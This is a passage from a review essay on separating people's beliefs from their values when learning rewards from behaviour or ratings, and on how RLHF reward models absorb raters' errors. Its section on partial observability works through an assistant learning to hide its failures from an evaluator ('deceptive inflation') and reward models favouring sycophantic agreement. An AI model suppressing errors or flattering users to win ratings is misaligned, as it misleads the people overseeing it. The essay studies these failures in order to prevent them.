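Gong and Zhang (2020), in *What Is It You Really Want of Me?*, also try to infer beliefs and rewards together, but from people's ratings of a robot's behaviour. Their method, GeReL, assumes that a person imagines what she would have the robot do, given her reward and her beliefs about the robot, and that she rates behaviour higher the closer it is to this plan.

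In one simulation, a robot moves around a seven-by-seven grid, and the person rating it wrongly believes that its "up" and "down" commands are reversed. If she wants the robot to reach the top, she gives a high rating when it chooses "down", because she thinks this moves it up. An observer who assumes that she understands the commands concludes that she wants it at the bottom. Methods that made this assumption learned rewards opposite to the true ones. GeReL recovered the right pattern of rewards, and its error was less than half as large as when the same method assumed correct beliefs.

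Gong and Zhang then recruited people online to rate a robot that fetches coffee. The robot can carry an umbrella in the rain, but this may make it spill the coffee. One group saw a humanoid robot and the other a wheeled one. Each group had 20 people, of whom 12 gave usable responses. Before showing them how the robot behaved, Gong and Zhang asked what they believed and what they cared about, on a scale from 1 to 5:

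| | Wheeled robot | Humanoid robot |
|---|---|---|
| How much likelier is a spill with the umbrella? | 2.92 | 3.58 |
| How much do you care about the robot getting wet? | 2.83 | 3.67 |

In the simulated world, the humanoid was less likely to spill than the wheeled robot, but participants believed the opposite. From the ratings alone, GeReL inferred that people who saw the humanoid expected more spills and cared more about keeping the robot dry. Both findings matched the participants' own answers. When Gong and Zhang instead assumed that people knew the real risk, the method inferred that people cared more about keeping the *wheeled* robot dry.

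They don't explain this reversal in detail, but an example shows how it could happen. Suppose avoiding a spill is worth 10, and people in both groups think staying dry is only just worth the risk of using the umbrella. They put the risk at 40% for the humanoid and 20% for the wheeled robot, so staying dry must be worth 4 and 2 to them, respectively. If the real risks are 10% and 30%, an observer who assumes people know the real risks will put the value of staying dry at 1 for the humanoid and 3 for the wheeled robot. The observer gets the order wrong even though his only error is about what people believe the risks to be.

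The questionnaire is direct evidence about both beliefs and preferences, which is rare in this field, but it is a weak test of GeReL. The test involved only two comparisons, and random guesses would get both right one time in four. The result concerns the averages of two small groups, so it doesn't show that GeReL can infer what any particular person believes.

It is also unclear how much of the separation between beliefs and rewards came from the data. Gong and Zhang acknowledge that different combinations of the two can explain the same ratings, and that their method relies on prior assumptions about which combinations are likely. They argue that Armstrong and Mindermann's impossibility result doesn't apply because they assume they know how people turn beliefs and rewards into ratings. This is a fair reply to that theorem, but they concede that it doesn't resolve the ambiguity between beliefs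 and rewards.

### McDonald's and Burger King

A company deciding whether to open a restaurant has to guess what its rivals will do. Burger King may stay out of a town because it expects McDonald's to open there, or because it thinks the town is unprofitable. Economists usually assume that each company predicts its rivals correctly. Aguirregabiria and Magesan (2020), in *Identification and Estimation of Dynamic Games*, show how to test this assumption and, in some markets, do without it.

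They need a variable that affects what McDonald's does but has no direct effect on Burger King's profits. They use McDonald's existing stores, which influence where McDonald's opens next and so should influence what Burger King expects. In a simplified example that ignores the effects on later years, opening is worth 1 to Burger King if McDonald's stays out and −1 if McDonald's opens too. Staying out is worth 0, and $\sigma$ is 1.

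| Distance from existing McDonald's stores | Actual chance that McDonald's opens | Chance that Burger King expects | How often Burger King opens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 80% | 80% | 35% |
| Medium | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Far | 10% | 40% | 55% |

The economist sees only the two columns of actual behaviour. From how often Burger King opens, he works out that opening is worth −0.6 to it in near markets, 0 in medium ones and 0.2 in far ones. The value changes three times as much between medium and near markets as between medium and far ones, so Burger King's estimate of the chance that McDonald's opens must do the same. But the actual chance changes by 30 percentage points between medium and near markets and by 40 between medium and far ones. The economist can therefore tell, without knowing Burger King's profits, that its beliefs must be wrong in at least one type of market.

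To measure a firm's beliefs, a researcher has to assume that they are correct in some markets. Aguirregabiria and Magesan assume this for markets close to the rival's existing stores. In the example, the value of opening falls by 0.6 when the chance of competition rises by 0.3, so competition lowers the value of opening by 2 for Burger King. The value of 0.2 in far markets then implies that Burger King expects McDonald's to open there 40% of the time.

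If he assumed instead that Burger King was right in all three kinds of market, the best straight line through the data would put the cost of competition at only about 1.1. Aguirregabiria and Magesan found significant evidence of mistaken beliefs in their data on the two chains, and a bias in the same direction. When they assumed that beliefs were correct, competition appeared to matter much less than when they allowed for mistaken beliefs.

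The method would give wrong results if distance affected profits for another reason. For example, if towns far from existing McDonald's stores were also expensive for Burger King to supply, the economist would wrongly attribute its reluctance to open there to fear of competition. Separate data on profits would make this error easier to detect. In related work, Aguirregabiria considers what an economist can learn about firms' beliefs from their choices alone, and what data on demand or costs can add.

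### Do people store beliefs and costs separately?

All these methods assume that a person has beliefs and an objective that combine to produce her behaviour. She might instead have learned by trial and error what to do in each situation. Sohn and Jazayeri (2021) tested this in *Validating model-based Bayesian integration using prior–cost metamers*. They paired *priors* (how often different situations occur) with costs so that different pairs called for exactly the same behaviour, then switched people from one pair to another.

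Suppose a woman sees a light for a short time and has to press a button for the same length of time. Her sense of time is imprecise, so her best estimate is halfway between the duration she perceived and the average duration she has come to expect. At first the average is 800 milliseconds, and she earns most by matching the light exactly. The experimenters then raise the average to 840 milliseconds, which should lengthen her estimates by 20 milliseconds. They also start giving the highest reward for presses that are 20 milliseconds shorter than the light. The two changes cancel, so the best response to each perceived duration is the same as before.

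If she has only learned which response works for each perceived duration, she has no reason to change anything. If she keeps track of durations and rewards separately, she has to learn about both changes. Unless she learns them at exactly the same pace, her responses will drift away from the best ones for a while and then return. These temporary mistakes are evidence that her beliefs are separate from her objective.

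Sohn and Jazayeri found support for the idea that people learn beliefs and cost functions separately in a timing task, but not in a task where people had to correct for a cursor that moved at an angle to their hand. Researchers had explained behaviour in both tasks the same way. In the cursor task, an observer might therefore find a belief and a cost function that fit a person's movements perfectly, even though the person hadn't learned the two separately.

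When someone follows a moving dot with a cursor, she may lag behind because she can't see exactly where it is, or because moving faster takes more effort. Straub and Rothkopf (2022), in *Putting perception into action with inverse optimal control for continuous psychophysics*, try to separate these two causes. They simulate a person who estimates the dot's position from noisy vision and chooses movements that balance accuracy against effort. They then find the amounts of visual and movement noise, and the weight given to effort, that best explain how people followed the dot.

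Earlier analyses of such tracking experiments ignored the effort and variability of movement, and made people's vision look less precise than it did in conventional tests. Straub and Rothkopf's estimates agreed better with those tests, which supports their estimate of how well people see. But the tests don't check their estimates of effort, or of what people believed about how the dot would move.

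### Better fit and independent evidence

| Study | What separates beliefs from objectives | Evidence beyond a better fit |
|---|---|---|
| Reddy and colleagues | Known goals in the training tasks | Players did better with help, though slower flight may explain this |
| Anderson and colleagues | Servers want only to win | Actual results of serves, which show what servers should have believed |
| Herman and colleagues | The agent's beliefs are correct | Known answers in simulations |
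| Gong and Zhang | Prior assumptions and a model of how people give ratings | Known answers in simulations; participants' own answers, for the direction of two differences |
| Aguirregabiria and Magesan | A rival's existing stores affect profits only through its next decision, and beliefs are correct near them | The rival's actual decisions, which show what a firm should have expected |
| Sohn and Jazayeri | The experimenters set both the prior and the cost | Responses after a switch, which supported separate learning in one task of two |
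| Straub and Rothkopf | A model of noise and effort | Conventional vision tests, for perception only |

The economists compare the beliefs they infer with actual outcomes. If they have inferred a belief correctly, the comparison can show that it is false, but it can't show whether they have. When a server's inferred beliefs disagree with the results of his serves, he may be misjudging his serves, or the economists may have inferred his beliefs incorrectly.

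Simulations let researchers measure the error exactly, because they programmed the simulated person's beliefs. But they usually also program that person to choose in the way their method assumes. If real people choose differently, the method may wrongly attribute the difference to a false belief or a strange preference.

A more demanding test would change a person's beliefs and check whether the inferred preferences stay the same. Gong and Zhang, for example, could have told participants how often each robot really spilled the coffee and then collected new ratings. If the method had separated beliefs from preferences correctly, its estimate of the spills people expected should have moved towards the real figures, while its estimate of how much they minded a wet robot should not have changed.

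## What follows for systems that learn human values

A system that is meant to help people will often know things they don't. If it learned what they want from their behaviour, it may go wrong in the following way:

1. People act, and judge the actions of others, partly on false beliefs.
2. A reward fitted to their choices by a method that ignores those beliefs absorbs the errors.
3. The reward can still fit the choices perfectly, so a good fit doesn't reveal the problem.
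4. The system then pursues the reward with a better world model than the people had.
5. It may therefore pursue their mistakes as if they were wishes.

Suppose the people who rate an AI system's medical advice believe that antibiotics cure colds. They want patients to get well, so they prefer answers that recommend antibiotics. If the system learns from their ratings that recommending antibiotics is good in itself, it will keep recommending them even if it can predict that they won't help.

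### How far the premises hold

People's false beliefs affect what they say they want. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) reports earlier research in which students' preferences about education rested partly on mistaken folk theories and changed when researchers corrected those theories.

A fitted reward doesn't absorb every error, though. If some raters overestimate a drug and others underestimate it, their mistakes largely cancel. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) similarly found that when a language model learned from the majority vote among its own answers, wrong votes did little harm because the errors differed from one question to the next and didn't push training in a common direction. The paper predicts more harm where many people share a misconception.

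In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and Dekoninck (2026) trained models on arithmetic with automatic checkers that made systematic mistakes. Checkers that rejected some correct answers had much the same effect as random noise. Checkers that accepted some wrong answers could make performance collapse, depending on which wrong answers they accepted rather than how many mistakes they made overall. Neither study used human raters, but the shared misconception about antibiotics leads people to accept a wrong answer, so it probably causes the harmful kind of error.

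The reward must also be flexible enough to compensate for the error. If it can depend only on whether the patient recovers, it can't favor antibiotics themselves, and it will fit the raters' choices poorly.

When a learned reward can compensate for the raters' misconception, testing it on new choices by the same raters won't reveal the error, because they still have the same misconception. Even where two explanations predict different behaviour, the difference may be tiny. Suppose a student revises every day for 99 days and sits an exam on the hundredth. A model in which she revises because she enjoys it is right 99% of the time, while a model in which she revises for the exam, but which has her timetable wrong on two days, is right only 98% of the time.

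A system that planned with the people's own false beliefs would do roughly what they would have done. A better world model can turn errors in the reward into bad decisions, as it did with the maintenance software. This doesn't always happen, so the conclusion is only that the system *may* pursue people's mistakes.

### Reward models trained on comparisons

Developers of language models often use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters compare two answers to the same prompt, and a network called a *reward model* learns to give the preferred answer a higher score. The usual assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry model, is that raters prefer answer $y$ to answer $y'$ with probability

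$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\{-[r(x,y)-r(x,y')]\}},$$

where $x$ is the prompt and $r$ the score. This is the softmax rule for two options. The developers then train the language model to write answers that score highly.

Although nobody fits a planner or a world model to the raters here, the Bradley–Terry model is itself a model of their behaviour and can still get their beliefs wrong. It treats the raters' choices as evidence of how good the answers are, when they show only how good the raters *expect* the answers to be.

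An observer using IRL at least subtracts the consequences he thinks a person expects, but a reward model makes no such correction. The woman who fears the lift expects a penalty of 6 for taking it and 4 for taking the stairs. A reward model trained on her comparisons would score "take the lift" 2 points below "take the stairs", even though the lift is better by 2 at the true odds of one breakdown in ten trips.

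Small biases can have large effects after training. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers a bias that raises the chance of raters preferring one answer from 50% to 53%. This adds $\ln(0.53/0.47) \approx 0.12$ to that answer's score relative to the other. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, start from the standard result for ideal training,

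$$\pi_\beta(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\,e^{\beta r(x,y)},$$

where $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the language model before this training and $\beta$ is the strength of the optimisation. If the two answers were equally likely at first, a $\beta$ of 20 makes the favoured one $e^{2.4} \approx 11$ times as likely as the other.

Shapira and colleagues also tested public reward models on factual questions where the user had suggested a wrong answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing replies scored higher on average. They then sampled several answers from a language model and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of samples grew, agreement became more common on the prompts where agreeing replies had scored higher and less common on the others.

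Raters can prefer agreement in most comparisons without causing this bias, because the bias depends on the average of the log-odds. If raters choose an agreeing answer 60% of the time against each of two corrections, but only 10% of the time against a third, the average is −0.46, and the corrections get the higher average score. A few very convincing corrections can therefore outweigh many comparisons in which raters slightly favor agreement.

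These results come close to showing that reward models learn raters' factual errors, but raters may also prefer agreeable answers they know are wrong because they find them kinder. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this bias is stronger when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, since she is more likely to share the prompt's misconception, but they didn't test this.

Raters may also be wrong about the system's abilities. A short route along a cliff saves time for a self-driving car that drives perfectly, but a less skilful car should take the long way round. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) showed some people a video of a car driving well and others a video of it crashing. Both groups then compared pairs of recordings in which the car always drove legally. The group that had seen the crash preferred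 the cautious driving more often. The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from a group that saw no video.

Dandekar and colleagues trained an agent to cross a grid with cliffs, using comparisons from a simulated rater. When the agent acted at random half the time, its average return was −8.5 if the rater expected no random actions and −7.4 if the rater knew how often they occurred.

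### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

People may also misjudge what a system has just done. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, describe an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand had to grasp a ball. People watching on video sometimes thought the hand had succeeded when it was only in front of the ball, so they rewarded the wrong behaviour.

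Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analysed this problem mathematically. Their evaluator sees an observation $o$, such as a log file, instead of the full course of events $s$. She forms a belief $B(s' \mid o)$ about what happened and judges by the return she expects. If the learning method assumes that she saw everything, it learns

$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B(s' \mid o(s))\,G(s'),$$

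where $G$ is the true return. The system then maximises how good events look to her.

Suppose an assistant tries to install some software. A failure with an error message is worth −5 to the user. A failure with the message suppressed is worth −6, because the user doesn't find out. When the evaluator sees a log with no message, she thinks there is a 20% chance of a hidden failure and an 80% chance that the assistant never tried, which is worth 0. She therefore values the silent log at 0.2 × (−6) = −1.2, which is better than −5, so the assistant learns to hide its failures. She would prefer a log with the error message only if she thought a hidden failure was more than 83% likely.

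Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*. The system gets a better rating by making the evaluator overestimate its results. In *overjustification*, the system gives up real value to stop her from underestimating them. For example, if she suspects that a short log means nothing happened, the assistant may learn to print a long one that she would rather not read. Lang and colleagues prove that when what happened fully determines what the evaluator observes, a policy that looks best to her but isn't must show at least one of these faults compared with a policy that is best.

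Developers who knew the evaluator's beliefs could look for returns that explain her judgements given what she thought had happened. Her judgements still couldn't be used to distinguish between returns whose differences average to zero under her beliefs for everything she might see. Similarly, the woman's choices revealed only the average of her rewards for a breakdown and a safe arrival. In four tests with simulated evaluators, standard RLHF never found the best policy, while a method given the evaluator's beliefs found it in three. Lang and colleagues attribute one of those three to luck, since the judgements had left the returns ambiguous. They prove that when no ambiguity remains, small errors about her beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred returns.

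Lang and Forré describe an evaluator's beliefs in terms of a few features, because people don't form probabilities over every possible course of events. Suppose an evaluator gives 1 point to code that works and −10 to a security hole. She rates one working program 1 because she misses its security hole. If none of the other programs has a hole, her ratings don't show how she values holes, and a learner could even conclude that she likes them.

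If the data also includes a working program with a hole that she notices, she rates it −9. A learner that accounts for what she missed will infer the correct penalty of 10 for a security hole. A learner that treats both holes as noticed has ratings of 1 and −9 for programs with the same features. It fits the average, −4, and infers a penalty of only 5.

It is hard for the learner to find out what the human rater missed. Lang and Forré prove that the learner's account of the rater's beliefs needn't match them exactly, as long as it meets two requirements. It must be able to express every combination of values and ratings that a correct account could, and within it the ratings must leave no ambiguity about her values. But a more flexible account leaves at least as much ambiguity, so meeting the first requirement can make the second harder to meet. Lang and Forré suggest building the account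 from the internal features of a large AI model, but they haven't tried it.

### Means mistaken for ends

The reward learned from a person can be wrong even when her beliefs are true. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) consider a person who compares short records of behaviour by adding the rewards in each record to the value $V$ of the state where it ends. The standard method assumes that she counts only the rewards in the record. Marklund and colleagues prove that if she compares single steps from the same state, and the comparisons link all the states, the method learns $V$ plus a constant as the reward, so anything that leads to something good counts as good in itself.

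Their example has three states and can be illustrated by an assistant that applies for grants. It waits 100 days on average for a chance to apply, spends a day on forms at a cost of 1, and receives a grant worth 20 the next day. It then waits again. A cycle takes about 102 days and earns 19, or about 0.19 a day. The assistant can also keep filling in forms indefinitely.

A person who understands all this values being at the forms stage 18.6 more than waiting, because the grant is close, and values the day of the grant 19.8 more than waiting. A system that treats these values as rewards will fill in forms forever, because its learned reward for doing so is 18.6 a day, compared with less than 0.4 a day for getting grants. In fact it loses 1 every day, the worst possible result.

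A much smaller error has the same effect. If the learned reward were correct except that it gave a day of forms 1 instead of −1, forms would appear to earn 1 a day and grants only 0.21.

The example depends on the system being unable to return to the rewarding state often, but able to stay in a state that is valuable only for what it leads to. Marklund and colleagues prove the result only for their example, but they point to a similar failure in the video game Montezuma's Revenge. An agent with a learned reward had to climb a ladder on its way to a key, but it stayed at the top.

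### When imitation is enough

For some uses, a system can learn to do what people do without separating their beliefs from their values. A program that finishes sentences in someone's style only has to reproduce behaviour that is already good enough, and so does a robot that repeats a skilled worker's movements on the same production line. Both will copy people's mistakes but needn't make them worse. End-to-end training also works without the separation when the designers can score results with their own evaluative objective, as engineers do when they tune an MPC planner.

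Imitation isn't enough if the system is supposed to do better than the people it learns from, correct their beliefs or work in conditions they haven't faced. Direct preference optimisation, a popular alternative to RLHF, trains the language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model, but this doesn't avoid the problem either. Lang and colleagues show that it still maximises an implicit reward that matches the evaluators' judgements, so it can also lead to deceptive inflation and overjustification.

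### A smoker who would carry on anyway

Knowing someone's beliefs may not be enough to determine what he values. Suppose a man has smoked for decades and would continue even if there were a treatment that always worked. An assistant that concludes he values smoking will predict his behaviour correctly in many circumstances, but it might also offer him cigarettes, which most people would think a mistake.

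A smoker may be in denial about the harm, or convinced that he would start again after any treatment. Either false belief would help explain his behaviour. He may also know all the facts, say that he wants to stop, and smoke because he is addicted. Overhauling the lift could show why the woman took the stairs, but changing the smoker's environment won't reliably separate these explanations from the theory that he values smoking, because they all predict that he smokes. People use what they know about addiction to choose between them.

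Someone could object that a smoker who says "I want to stop" really does prefer to smoke and is wrong about himself. Evidence about his lungs or his views on health can't settle this, because the dispute is about whether his choices or his considered judgement should count as his values. One plausible proposal is to give more weight to choices people make after reflection, advice or a trial period, but this is one of the normative assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann said an observer can't avoid. In the meantime, an assistant could avoid offering him cigarettes unprompted but still tell him where to buy them if he asks.

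### Preferences formed while choosing

A more radical reply is that there may be no settled preference to recover. Dandekar and colleagues cite psychological research by Lichtenstein and Slovic on how people can form preferences while being asked about them. A rater with no settled view about two poems may form one only because she has to choose, so it makes little sense to ask which poem she preferred beforehand.

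This limits the argument but doesn't refute it, because the argument requires only that people would accept a correction in some cases. A rater who learns that antibiotics don't work on colds will probably say that her earlier preference was a mistake. The students whose educational preferences changed are harder to classify, because they may have discovered what they wanted all along or formed new preferences.

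*Constructive Alignment* avoids this question by proposing that a system's interactions with people should not, on average, increase the errors in the beliefs that shape their preferences. A developer could follow this rule without assuming a hidden reward function, but someone would still have to decide which beliefs are wrong.

### Five remedies

| Remedy | Main cost | What remains unsolved |
|---|---|---|
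| Fit the world model to prediction alone and freeze it | Worse decisions when no available model is accurate | What the people believed |
| Keep the evaluative objective apart from any tuned one | Retuning whenever the model changes | Nobody has a written copy of human values |
| Infer beliefs and reward together | More data and stronger assumptions | Several divisions may fit equally well |
| Ask people what they believe | Time, and the risk of influencing them | Beliefs nobody thinks to ask about |
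| Stay uncertain over the possible divisions | Questions, delay and missed opportunities | The right division may not be on the list |

A world model fitted to prediction alone remains usable for other goals, and its accuracy also helps with learning the reward. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) shows that errors in the learner's own beliefs about the situation add a term to the reward error, separate from the error due to having too few comparisons. But freezing the model does not correct for people's false beliefs, and combining an accurate model with a reward learned from mistaken people is the risk described in the argument.

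Keeping the evaluative objective separate takes little effort when there is one, as with the district heating controller. Language model developers could keep their corrections separate too. Shapira and colleagues propose a penalty for agreeing with a user's false belief, just large enough to stop training from making such agreement more common. If developers store the penalty separately, they can remove it once the raters' comparisons improve. If they train a new reward model on the combined score, they can no longer tell which part was the correction. Even if they store the penalty separately, the rest of the reward is learned from people's choices and may contain other mistakes.

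Inferring beliefs and rewards together addresses the problem more directly. In *Reward Learning*, Van Roy (2025) describes a method that learns both $r$ and $V$ from comparisons by assuming that people add the value of the final state to the rewards in each record. When two records end in the same state, $V$ cancels. If the woman compares a completed lift ride with a completed climb, both ending safely at her desk, her fear of breakdowns should not affect the comparison, which leaves a penalty of 1 against 4. This works only if she judges what happened and ignores the risk. The people who had seen the car crash apparently didn't ignore it, since they favoured the more cautious recording even when neither showed an accident. The studies that estimated beliefs and preferences together also relied on known goals or other strong assumptions to choose between explanations that fit equally well.

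Asking people what they believe provides evidence that their choices can't. A developer who asks raters whether antibiotics cure colds will discover the misconception at once, but must first think to ask. Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing raters how the current system behaves before they compare its outputs. They warn that the examples must be representative, because a developer could steer the ratings by choosing which ones to show.

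*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) suggests a way to use such information. Developers train a model to respond to an explicit description of its evaluator, then replace that description with one of an ideal evaluator at deployment. To remove a particular error this way, they must be able to describe it.

A system that stays uncertain can work out when a question is worth asking. Suppose an assistant knows that the lift breaks down once in ten trips, and thinks it equally likely that the woman dislikes the ride or fears a breakdown. The lift's true burden on her is then either 6 or 2, which averages 4, the same as the stairs. If the assistant asks which explanation is right, it can choose the stairs in the first case and the lift in the second, for an average burden of 3. The question is worth asking if it adds a burden of less than 1. Van Roy similarly points out that when King Midas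 wished for everything he touched to turn to gold, the genie could have asked whether he meant food as well.

The assistant can do this only if it can detect where it is uncertain. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) gives less weight to rewards on which human annotators disagree. This should help with ambiguous cases, but if all the annotators believe that antibiotics cure colds, they will agree, and the method will not discount the rewards based on that mistake.
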